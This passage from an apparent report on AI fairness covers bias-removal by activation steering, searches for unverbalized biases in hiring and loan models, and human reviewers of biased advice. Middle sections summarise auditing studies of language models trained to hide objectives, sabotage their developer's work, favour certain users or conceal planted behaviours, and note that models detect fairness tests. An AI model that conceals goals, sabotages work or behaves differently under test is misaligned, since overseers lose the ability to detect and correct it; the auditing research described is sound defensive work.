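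4. When the model reads a résumé, replace each activation v with v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u. This moves it to the midpoint along u and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged.

If the averages for the two groups lie at 6 and 2 along the race direction, the midpoint is 4. An activation at 5 moves down by 1 and an activation at 1.5 moves up by 2.5, so both end at 4. Setting all activations along this direction to zero would be simpler, but in early trials it damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

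Karvonen and Marks found the directions using invented scenarios from an earlier study, then applied the edit to the real résumés. Averaged over the four instructions, the gap fell below 2.5 points for every model and setting they tried, and usually below 1 point. A few individual combinations still had larger gaps, up to 5.4 points. The edit also reduced scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

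Closing the gap had very different consequences for candidates in different models. These are interview rates with the details about Meta, again averaged over the four instructions:

| | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% | 45.5% | 33.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3% | 58.6% | 66.9% | 67.1% |

In Mistral, Black candidates lost their advantage and White candidates gained nothing. This is the levelling-down problem from the mulching satire. In Gemma-3 12B, both groups got more interviews. A metric that measures only the gap between the groups would score these two repairs about equally.

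The edit's main limitation for this argument is that someone must first name the attribute and supply texts that differ in it. Editing the race and gender directions can't be expected to remove a bias about religion or a candidate's hobbies. The edit also requires access to the model's activations, so Karvonen and Marks could apply it only to open-weight models, not to GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini.

Later work suggests that such directions often carry over between tasks. In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026), race directions learned from individual datasets reduced the effect of race in seven of eight combinations of direction and dataset. But one direction learned from COMPAS data made the effect on COMPAS data worse when applied strongly.

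Researchers have also found information about race inside models whose decisions look fair. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave open-weight models 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in racially associated names. The models approved both groups at equal rates, but the internal difference between the two sets of names grew from layer to layer. Multiplying that difference many times and adding it back into certain layers reversed nearly all decisions in some tests. Ordinary applications aren't processed with this change, so the result doesn't show that the models discriminate in normal use. A more practical worry is that another language model could make the mortgage model biased against Black-associated names by repeatedly rewording the prompt, without asking it to discriminate.

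### Searching for factors that nobody listed

Karvonen and Marks themselves chose to test race and gender. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the choice of what to test. They looked for unverbalized biases, which are factors that shift a model's decisions but that the model doesn't cite as reasons. They call any systematic shift a "bias", whether or not it is unfair.

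Their method starts with a language model that reads 30 applications, but no decisions, and proposes factors that might sway a biased judge. It also describes how to make each factor more prominent in an application and how to remove it. A second model uses those descriptions to write two versions of many applications, and a third discards factors whose paired versions differ in other ways too. Across hiring, loans and university admissions, the first model proposed 647 factors, of which 321 remained after the team removed duplicates and poor variations.

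The model under test then decides on both versions of each application and writes its reasons. Most pairs get the same decision twice and give no information about the factor's effect, so McNemar's test uses only the pairs where the decision changes. Let b be the number of pairs in which the model approves only the version with the factor, and c the number in which it approves only the version without it. If the factor has no effect, b and c should be about equal. In its simplest form, the test calculates (b − c)² / (b + c), and a large result means chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

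Testing many factors creates false alarms. With 90 factors that have no effect and the usual 5% threshold, four or five would appear to matter by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divided the threshold by the number of factors tested. They classed a factor that passed this stricter threshold as an unverbalized bias if the model cited it in no more than 30% of the flipped pairs. Dismissing a factor as irrelevant also counted as citing it.

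### One sentence about religion

In one loan test, the two versions of each application differed by a sentence giving the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than those from the majority religion, over 2,500 applications. It cited religion in 12.4% of the pairs in which the two versions received different decisions.

A gap of 3.7 points means that about 92 more applications succeeded only in the minority version than only in the majority version. The reported probability of such an imbalance arising by chance is just under one in a million. This implies that the outcome flipped in roughly 350 pairs, about 221 in favor of the minority version and 129 in favor of the majority version, which gives a test statistic of 92² / 350, or about 24. The model cited religion in about 43 of the flipped pairs.

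That low share overstates how much the model left out. The researchers let the models' answers vary randomly, so some decisions would flip even between identical applications. If religion caused only the surplus of 92 flips, the other 258 happened by chance, with no influence of religion for the model to cite. A model that cited religion in all 92 would have a citation rate of 26%, and the study would still classify the bias as unverbalized. But 43 is less than half of 92, so on these assumptions the model didn't cite religion in most of the cases where it changed the decision.

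The evidence is stronger for ethnicity. When the same model saw applications that stated the applicant's ethnicity, it approved minority applicants 6 percentage points more often over 1,490 pairs. By the same arithmetic, about 150 decisions flipped, with 89 more flips favoring minority applicants than going against them, and the model cited ethnicity in two or three of the 150. One applicant was a janitor who reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model wrote that the income didn't fit the job and might indicate fraud. When it described him as African American, the model called the same income strong and approved the loan.

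### What the search found in seven models

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025 and obtained 52 positive results, with effects of 1.5 to 6 points. Some of these repeat the same bias in another form, such as changing a first name instead of a pronoun. In 46 of the 52, the factor was gender, race, ethnicity or religion, and every one of those favoured women or minorities. Most of what the search found was therefore already on ordinary lists of protected attributes. The other six results involved three factors:

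| Factor favoured | Task | Models | Effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish ability | Hiring | QwQ-32B | 4.0 |
| Good English | Loans | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.5, 4.8, 2.1 |
| Formal tone | Loans | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B | 3.3, 4.4 |

One loan applicant requested $73,937 for a vacation. Gemma 3 27B rejected the application when the text was casual, and its explanation described the loan's purpose as a serious warning sign. It approved the application when the text was formal, with the explanation that the applicant's finances outweighed that concern. Across the test, the model's explanations cited tone in only 2.4% of the pairs where the two versions received different decisions.

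These factors support the claim that lists of protected attributes are incomplete, though perhaps less strongly than they first appear to. Poor English can be a proxy for national origin, which many laws protect. Spanish may also be a proxy. The job advertisement didn't ask for any language, and in a follow-up with four other models, fluent Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German made little difference. If the models had valued languages in general, all three should have helped. (The follow-up used only 200 pairs per language, and none of its results survived the correction for multiple tests.)

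*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested 18 models that grade call-centre workers from transcripts. It varied 13 factors listed by hand, including unprotected ones such as politeness, formality and the worker's past scores. Depending on the model, this changed between 5.4% and 13.0% of yes-or-no judgements. Showing the model a worker's past scores caused some of the worst inconsistency, up to 16.4%. These rates count changes in either direction, so they measure how unstable the grades are but don't show which workers are harmed. Instructions to be fair helped only modestly.

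Written reasons sometimes do reveal what influenced a decision. When Arcuschin and colleagues applied the English test to hiring, good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, but the model cited it in 79% of responses. This effect was much larger than any in the table, and a reviewer could have found it just by reading the responses. Models also differ in how much they disclose. GPT-4.1 mentioned one factor related to race in 6% of its ordinary responses, while Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5%. The method found no unverbalized biases in Grok's admissions decisions, but this isn't evidence that those decisions were fair, partly because Grok discussed demographic factors so openly that the method excluded most of them before testing.

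### What the search can miss

To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in Gemma 3 27B by instructing it to favour or reject applicants according to a particular factor. In 40 tests they also told the model to hide the factor from its reasoning, and the method detected 34 of those biases (85%). In another 40 tests Gemma stated the bias openly, and the method correctly excluded all of them. The method missed six hidden biases because the model that checked for citations misclassified the factor as cited in the reasoning.

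The 85% figure doesn't show how often the method would find a bias that nobody suspects. The researchers took the planted factors from the method's own list of proposals, so the test skipped the hardest step, which is coming up with the right factor. The planted instructions also told the model always to approve or always to reject, which should be easier to detect than a shift of 3 points.

The method tests only the factors that the first model proposes. These can be specific: the hiring list included skill at operating equipment and willingness to relocate. A method like this might therefore have caught a preference for floor-buffing, if the applications it read had led the first model to propose that factor. But the results vary from run to run. In five runs on the same loan data with the same model, the method found a gender bias every time, a bias towards formal tone four times and an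 ethnicity bias twice.

The argument for human review depends on the rule that metrics measure only what people already know about. The search is a partial exception, because it found unlisted factors by comparing approval rates, without anyone having to suspect them beforehand. It still tested a finite list, though one much longer than New York's. A committee that relied on the models' stated reasons would have missed most of these effects.

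People must still decide which of the effects found by the search are wrong. A preference for Spanish speakers might be reasonable for a job serving Spanish-speaking customers, but not for the technical job in the test. A lender that turns people down for writing casually is harder to defend, unless tone predicts repayment, and even then some would call it unfair. Reviewers can discuss this without a faithful explanation from the model, because they already know from the paired test what changed the decision.

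### Newer models

The bias against White and male candidates may have come from efforts to remove the opposite bias. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models released between 2023 and 2026 more than 24,000 pairs of profiles each. GPT-3.5, the oldest, favoured White-associated names by 2.1 points. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black-associated names, by up to 3 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

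*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) gives more direct evidence about the cause. Models trained only on naturally occurring text responded weakly to demographic details, while models trained further to follow human norms and preferences responded far more strongly. The further training helped women and Black candidates but penalised disabled candidates, whom New York's audits don't cover.

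The wording of a job advertisement can also change the direction of the bias. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), inclusive language led some models to favour non-White candidates, while language about cultural fit led some to penalise them. An employer that tests a model with one advertisement therefore can't assume the result holds for others.

The latest models look better on race and gender. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent about 40,000 hiring, lending and medical triage requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of their 36 planned comparisons by racial group showed a significant gap. A candidate's place in the list affected rankings at least as much as any demographic difference they measured. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) reports that demographic details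 had no significant effect on the scores or ranks that GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol gave to job candidates. Changing those details altered the shortlist about as much as rerunning the same model, or less.

Fairness test results call for caution because models can often detect such tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four copies of one application under names associated with different races, the models ranked all four equally. When asked later what the request was for, they nearly always identified a test of fairness or bias. The models also ranked copies equally when only a hobby differed, so the ties don't show that they treat race specially. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on disguised tests, in which the candidates' qualifications also varied.

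Their prompts were also short, with no description of company culture and no instruction to accept only the best candidates, the additions that had exposed the bias in the models Karvonen and Marks tested. Names were the only signal of group membership, so the results don't show how these models treat applicants who write casually, make mistakes in English or mention their religion.

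## Searching models for flaws that researchers planted

Arcuschin and colleagues checked their search by planting biases in a model and counting how many the search found. Researchers can test explanations, and the people who read them, in the same way. Madsen and colleagues value explanations because they might reveal a bias too specific for anyone to have listed. This is hard to confirm with an ordinary model, because if reviewers find nothing, the model may be sound or they may have missed something. If researchers plant a flaw without telling the reviewers what it is, they can check whether the reviewers find it. They can also give reviewers a sound model to count false alarms.

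### X-rays with a telltale tag

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran such a test on image models by planting spurious signals, which are features of the training data that predict the answer but are irrelevant to the task. The team pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, then trained a model to judge bone age. The model learned to rely on the tag. The team made similar models for knee arthritis and dog breeds, and also used a striped pattern and a blurred background as signals.

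To confirm that a model relied on a signal, researchers added the signal to images the model had put in other classes and measured how often it switched to the class linked with the signal. Flawed models switched more than 85% of the time, while models without the flaw switched less than 10% of the time.

The researchers tested three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution highlights the pixels that most influenced a prediction. Concept activation, in a version called TCAV, measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images, such as X-rays with tags. Training point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

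The attribution maps highlighted a visible tag whether or not the model relied on it. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For dog pictures, the four attribution methods scored 0.71 to 0.88 on the model that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 on the model that didn't. A highlighted tag was therefore poor evidence that the model used it, though the two models' scores differed more clearly for hand X-rays. Attribution and TCAV both had difficulty detecting the blur, even when the researchers tested for it directly.

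The team then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a dog breed model for use. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The team warned only some of them about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
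|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations rated the flawed model 3, significantly lower than the 4 given by people who saw only predictions. The explanations made them more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Those who saw training images were just as unsure about the sound model. Even with a warning, only the TCAV group rejected the flawed model.

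The methods helped mainly with signals that someone already suspected, because the user has to choose what to examine. TCAV tests only the concepts a user supplies, and its scores for ordinary concepts, such as parts of the wrist, were much the same in sound and flawed models. An attribution map can expose a tag only if the reviewer picks an image that contains one. Madsen and colleagues' chess club example is an easier case, because readers already know that sex shouldn't affect hiring.

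These were small image models by today's standards, and *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) immediately challenged the result. It proposed another way to score explanations and argued that some explanations may reveal signals nobody suspected.

### A language model with a hidden objective

Expert teams did better on a problem that looks harder. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams with different levels of access investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

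The study's methods went well beyond reading an explanation. In one, the auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal information the model was trained to withhold.

AI agents later played the same game. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 post by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal representations. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents often fixated on an early idea, but running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. The training data search and the tools for examining internals were key to finding the objective. Anthropic also used this game to develop the agents, so the rates may overstate their ability.

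In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of models with known planted behaviours to train a small add-on that makes such models describe what they have learned. With the add-on, a replica of the 2025 model described 16 of 52 planted behaviours, compared with two without it. But the replica never stated the objective that connected them, which was to score well with reward models.

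### Benchmarks for AI auditors

Testing one model can't show which methods work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained it not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
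|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus making the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus making the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus forcing the first words of its replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus shifting its internals towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three successful methods used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, and without it they did no better than ordinary chat. The last method hurt the investigation because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued these false leads. Shenoy and colleagues' add-on reached 59% on the same benchmark, barely above the best result in the table.

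One of the 14 behaviours closely resembles discrimination against a group that nobody would put on a list of protected attributes. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, and none of the tools for examining the model's internals helped. When the investigator made the model write users' messages, many of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. This led the investigator to compare how the model treated people from different companies. On the models trained less strongly against confessing, the investigator identified the favouritism in 29 of 32 attempts.

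Examining internals did help with one model that had a hidden bias against AI regulation. The investigator succeeded in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, and in eight with a tool that breaks a model's activations into recognisable features. In another case, the same tool correctly pointed to programming test cases as the source of the fault, but the investigator kept asking general coding questions.

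Some failures to find a planted flaw may be weak evidence about the auditor, because planting doesn't always work. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check that only seven of 13 smaller models from the benchmark passed. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did.

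### What an expert adds

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) reports a test of an audit led by a human. The team trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher who does similar audits before real releases had two hours and the results from an automated auditing agent that had run about 2,100 test conversations. The researcher classified all five models correctly, which would happen one time in 32 if each classification were decided by a coin toss.

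The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Its notes on individual conversations nearly always flagged the sabotage, but averaging hid this evidence because even the harmless models often behaved erratically. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

That is good evidence for qualitative review, because reading cases revealed what a summary number did not show. It is less clearly evidence for explanations, because the researcher relied largely on what the models did, although one model wrote explicitly in its reasoning that its goal was sabotage. The researcher also knew what kind of misconduct to look for.

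A stronger AI auditor can find planted flaws from a model's outputs alone. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare, then made 24 flawed copies. In eight of the copies, they lowered the predicted risk for patients with a particular combination of two or three characteristics, for example from 50% to 27%. GPT-6 Astra, which could only submit data for invented patients and see the predictions, found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts, including every attempt on those eight copies. An attempt typically took 16 minutes.

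But the instructions had listed the three kinds of flaw, and a simple script written to look for them found all 24. The AI auditor also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 attempts on sound models. Across all the models, 60% of the reports that a program could check failed the check. Most of the failed reports described real but small irregularities, but 15% of all checkable reports described something the program couldn't find. Liu and Yang recommend that a program check each report before a person reads it.

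This kind of audit would probably have missed the fault in the hospital score. An auditor that sees only predictions can notice that a group's predicted risk doesn't fit the pattern, but it can't tell that the developers chose the wrong label.

### Flaws that nobody planted

Success at finding planted flaws may not carry over to natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training leaves traces inside a model, which may make a planted behaviour easier to find than one that arose by itself.

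In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three tools for reading a model's internals on natural behaviours rather than planted flaws. All three had helped in games with planted flaws. In one example of a natural behaviour, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed what a short program does in 26 of 30 tries, apparently because two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the inputs were renamed "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 tries. An AI predictor read conversations like this one and predicted whether a proposed edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two.

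The task differs from an audit because the predictor was given the odd behaviour and only had to work out the cause. The result still weakens the case for relying on these tools. Editing the prompt and rerunning the model did identify causes, and the paired tests of hiring models use the same method.

### Explanations that hide unfairness

An explanation can also make a model look fairer than it is. *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that approves members of one group if they score above 6 and members of another if they score above 5. A simplified explanation may report a single cutoff, which will be about 5.5 if the groups are the same size, and so wrong for both. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10 in each group. The model approves 40% of the first group and 50% of the second, but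 the explanation's rule would approve 45% of each, which hides the gap. When the first group made up only 27% of the population, LIME put the cutoff close to 5, so it described the majority's treatment fairly well and the minority's badly. Dai and colleagues suggest calculating the same fairness metric for the model and for the simplified rule, and penalising explanations for which the two differ. Both steps require someone to name the groups first, so they still depend on the list of protected attributes that explanations were supposed to make unnecessary.

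Popoola and Sheppard (2026) report in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that people can deliberately produce innocent-looking explanations for a discriminatory model.

### What an ethics committee would lack

The 2022 participants and the 2025 teams differed in many ways that could matter. The participants judged an image classifier from explanations that someone else had prepared, and only a quarter of them were machine learning researchers or practitioners. The teams were researchers who could question a language model, form a theory and test it. They were also playing a game about hidden objectives, so they had good reason to think there was something to find, while half the design of the 2022 study required participants to have no such hint. Suspicion alone doesn't explain the difference in results, since the warning in 2022 led only the TCAV group to reject the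 flawed model. The chance to run follow-up tests seems a more likely reason, although neither study isolated its effect.

An ethics committee that reads a developer's explanations is in much the same position as the participants of 2022. It usually can't query the model, search the training data or compare the model with a sound copy, and its members may have neither the training nor the time to read thousands of test conversations. Nobody has told them that a flaw exists, and if they notice something odd, they need a way to check whether it is real, because even a capable AI auditor reports problems in sound models. A committee could fill some of these gaps by hiring auditors and insisting on access, but it would still have to judge whether what they found was wrong, which researchers have already decided when they plant a flaw.

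## Professionals and volunteers who reviewed biased recommendations

Most people who oversee AI at work, such as recruiters and loan officers, see one recommendation at a time, sometimes with an explanation, and decide whether to follow it. They never examine the whole model. Several experiments have given reviewers in this position recommendations with known biases to test whether they catch unfair advice.

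### The European Commission's experiment

The main experiment comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The applicants were 528 members of the public from the same two countries. For the hiring task, each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. For the lending task, each received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back. The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Recruiters earned more if the person they picked had solved more sums, and bankers earned more if the person they picked had repaid more.

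The professionals saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and "interview" score, which came from a questionnaire on motivation and self-confidence. A group of 460 chose without advice from a model. Another 477 had advice from a discriminatory model, which used gender and nationality as inputs and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The remaining 474 had advice from a "fair" model.

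Both models' recommendations came with explanations. The professionals saw a mark beside each attribute, from two minuses to two pluses, showing how it had affected the recommendation. The researchers used LIME to work out the weights. The discriminatory model's explanations showed its bias about as clearly as explanations can, since a professional might see two pluses beside "male" and two minuses beside "female". The researchers also warned this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

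The team first tried standard debiasing methods from the toolkit AI Fairness 360, but could not reach satisfactory fairness metrics for gender and nationality at the same time. It instead made the "fair" model by dropping both inputs, though income and education may still have acted as proxies for them. Dropping the two inputs cut accuracy from about 92% to 85%. Both figures are probably too high because the team kept no separate data for testing.

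### Advice that barely changed decisions

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports that professionals who chose alone slightly favoured women, picking the woman about 54% of the time when a woman and a man were otherwise alike. In the same analysis, German professionals picked an Italian over an equivalent German about 44% of the time, while Italian professionals had almost no preference.

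Their choices were also no better than picking at random, and advice did not improve them:

| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Discriminatory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid by the borrowers chosen | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points repaid by the borrowers recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Sums solved by the workers chosen | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums solved by the workers recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

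Even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair model no more often than the discriminatory one, and afterwards they rated the two as equally fair despite the warning. Professionals who said they had relied on the AI had not followed it more than the others did.

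The advice still affected who was chosen. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared. With the discriminatory model, people became less likely to pick Italians, and the change was largest among Italian professionals, who had not been biased against Italians when they chose alone. The team's conference paper reports that the discriminatory model also turned the preference for women into discrimination against them, but its longer report finds that reversal among male professionals and describes the overall effect as less discrimination against men. These shifts were probably small, given how little even the strongest recommendations changed people's choices.

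Gaudeul and colleagues rightly conclude that human oversight did not prevent discrimination, but the professionals did reduce the effect of the discriminatory model's bias by mostly ignoring its recommendations. The model gave gender high importance, and if it had made the decisions itself, men would very likely have had a much larger advantage. The professionals ignored the fair model just as much, so their independence doesn't show that they could tell good advice from bad.

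### Reviewers' own preferences

Before choosing, 60% of the professionals said they preferred German applicants and 51% said they preferred men, although the group that worked without AI then tended to choose women. People also tended to favour applicants of their own nationality. These preferences influenced choices about as strongly with either model as without one. The researchers had worried that a fair model might help prejudiced people discriminate more precisely by giving them a neutral baseline to adjust, but they found no sign of this.

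Gaudeul and colleagues also write that the professionals overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences, and followed the discriminatory one more when it agreed with them. This pattern could arise without deliberate use of the advice, because someone who prefers men will often agree with a model that prefers men, even if they never look at its recommendations. In the same experiment, advice and personal preference each had a separate effect, which fits this simpler explanation.

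The fair model did not reduce German professionals' bias against Italians. The model did not take nationality as an input, but reviewers could still see it on their screens. An audit of the model alone would therefore have missed discrimination in the final decisions.

### Loyalty to the employer

Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals afterwards, and seven also took part in group discussions. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, the interviewees put the company first. They saw their job as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. One banker said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Some interviewees would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy.

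Most participants did not know whether their employer had any organised way of preventing discrimination. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and what to look for, as well as feedback on whether their decisions and the AI's were right. They thought they were better than AI at judging individual circumstances and "soft" qualities, and doubted that it could rate an interview. Some wanted explanations partly to reassure themselves that their own choice was correct, but explanations used this way would be less likely to change anyone's mind.

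Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common these attitudes are, and in the main survey, the professionals as a whole gave performance and fairness about equal weight. But the interviews suggest that a bias everyone can see may survive review because the reviewer regards it as company policy.

Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations monitor the decisions people make with AI, including their overrides, and let reviewers record their reasons. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the project, adds that reviewers should have data on their own performance and potential biases. Producing those data would require applying fairness metrics to the final decisions as well as to the model.

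### A women's college as the hidden input

The Commission's experiment displayed gender and nationality openly. A second experiment, reported in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024), compared an open bias with one that worked through a proxy. The researchers recruited 369 people in the United States, without selecting for financial expertise, to predict whether borrowers would repay small loans on time. They excluded those who failed more than one attention check, which left 350 participants.

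The loan records were real, but the researchers added an invented gender or college to each. They made women in the data less likely to repay, so that a model trained on the data would be biased against women. Some participants saw the borrower's gender and others saw the college. The model marked down applicants from women's colleges.

Each participant judged two sets of ten borrowers. In every set, the model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay. The researchers measured fairness by parity, the share of women accepted divided by the share of men accepted. The model alone has a parity of 0.67. Parity is the same as the impact ratio in New York's audits, except that it can rise above 1 if women are accepted at a higher rate than men.

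About 60% of participants also saw a bar chart of how much each displayed input had counted for or against the borrower. The model added up weighted inputs, so the bars came directly from its weights. The explanations were faithful for the inputs shown, but the chart left out some of the others. Between the two sets, the researchers told everyone that the model accepted women at about 65% of the rate for men and failed the four-fifths rule. Some of those who saw colleges also learned which colleges were associated with women.

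The table shows how the average changed. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

| | Gender shown | College shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Adding explanations** | | |
| Rating of the model's fairness | −0.89* | +0.11 |
| Parity | −0.13* | −0.10* |
| Acceptance of women, in percentage points | −13* | −7* |
| **Then disclosing the bias (and the link between college and gender)** | | |
| Rating of the model's fairness | −0.01 | −0.66* |
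| Parity | +0.09 | +0.16* |
| Acceptance of women, in percentage points | +8* | +10* |
| **Explanations and disclosures together, compared with neither** | | |
| Parity | +0.01 | +0.03 |

Explanations helped people recognise the open bias but not the bias that worked through colleges. In both cases, people who saw explanations accepted fewer women, so noticing that a model is unfair evidently doesn't stop someone from agreeing with it.

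The participants' written reasons suggest how this happened. Some who saw a negative bar beside a women's college wrote that the applicant hadn't gone to a good college, treating the model's bias as information about the college. Others deferred to the model even after the disclosure. One wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

Explanations also raised the accuracy of decisions by 4 percentage points with gender and 2 with colleges. But the researchers had built women's lower repayment into the data, so agreeing with the bias counted as correct. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would have recommended the explanations.

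Disclosing the bias and the link between colleges and gender helped people who had explanations. Without explanations, the same disclosures made people more aware of the unfairness in the college version but did not significantly change parity. Goyal and colleagues suggest that these people still couldn't tell which predictions to overturn. Practice may also have contributed to the improvement, and the study couldn't rule this out because every participant received some disclosure before the second set.

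The last row of the table matters most to an organisation choosing what to show its reviewers. People given both explanations and disclosures were better at recognising the bias, but their decisions were not significantly fairer than those of people given neither. The disclosures mostly offset the harm done by the explanations. Goyal and colleagues recommend disclosures for organisations that are going to use explanations anyway.

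In every condition, people working with the model made fairer decisions than the model made alone. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on rental housing in which explanations made people's decisions less fair, and the effect lasted after the researchers removed the AI and its explanations.

### When the reviewer reads a fairness metric

Goyal's disclosure showed reviewers a fairness metric once, between two rounds of decisions. In a more recent study, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) showed one beside each recommendation. They asked 48 volunteers in the United States to grant or deny parole to people with invented profiles based on the COMPAS records from Florida. Half the volunteers were Black and half white, with equal numbers of women and men.

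The explanation was a chart of the model's bias between ethnic groups. It used the positive predictive value (PPV), which here is the share of people the model would deny parole who really do go on to reoffend. The overall bias is

S = PPV(majority) − PPV(minority)

and a dashed line on the chart marked its size and direction. Bars showed how much each input contributed. To calculate an input's contribution, Daish and colleagues propose shuffling that input's values among people, measuring S again, and subtracting the average over several shuffles from the original. If S is 12 points, and shuffling the number of previous crimes brings it down to 5 on average, that input contributes 7.

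In the experiment, however, the researchers generated the chart's numbers at random rather than taking them from a model, so that half the charts showed high bias and half showed low bias. They also simulated the advice and balanced it across ethnicity, sex and whether the person had reoffended, so it was right exactly half the time.

Every volunteer made some decisions alone, some with balanced advice, and some with both advice and the chart. For each volunteer, the researchers measured the gap between how they treated Black and white candidates, and between how they treated women and men, regardless of which group they favored. The first four rows below are the average gaps, in percentage points. The last row is the calculated gap that chance alone would produce.

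| | Alone (8 decisions) | Advice (16 decisions) | Advice and chart (32 decisions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in accuracy, by ethnicity | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap in accuracy, by sex | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap in parole denials, by ethnicity | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| Gap in parole denials, by sex | 22.9 | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| Gap in accuracy expected by chance | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Daish and colleagues report that, by most of their measures, the chart significantly reduced both ethnic and sex bias compared with unaided judgement, but that the gain over balanced advice alone was marginal. Accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout, and people found the version with the chart harder to use.

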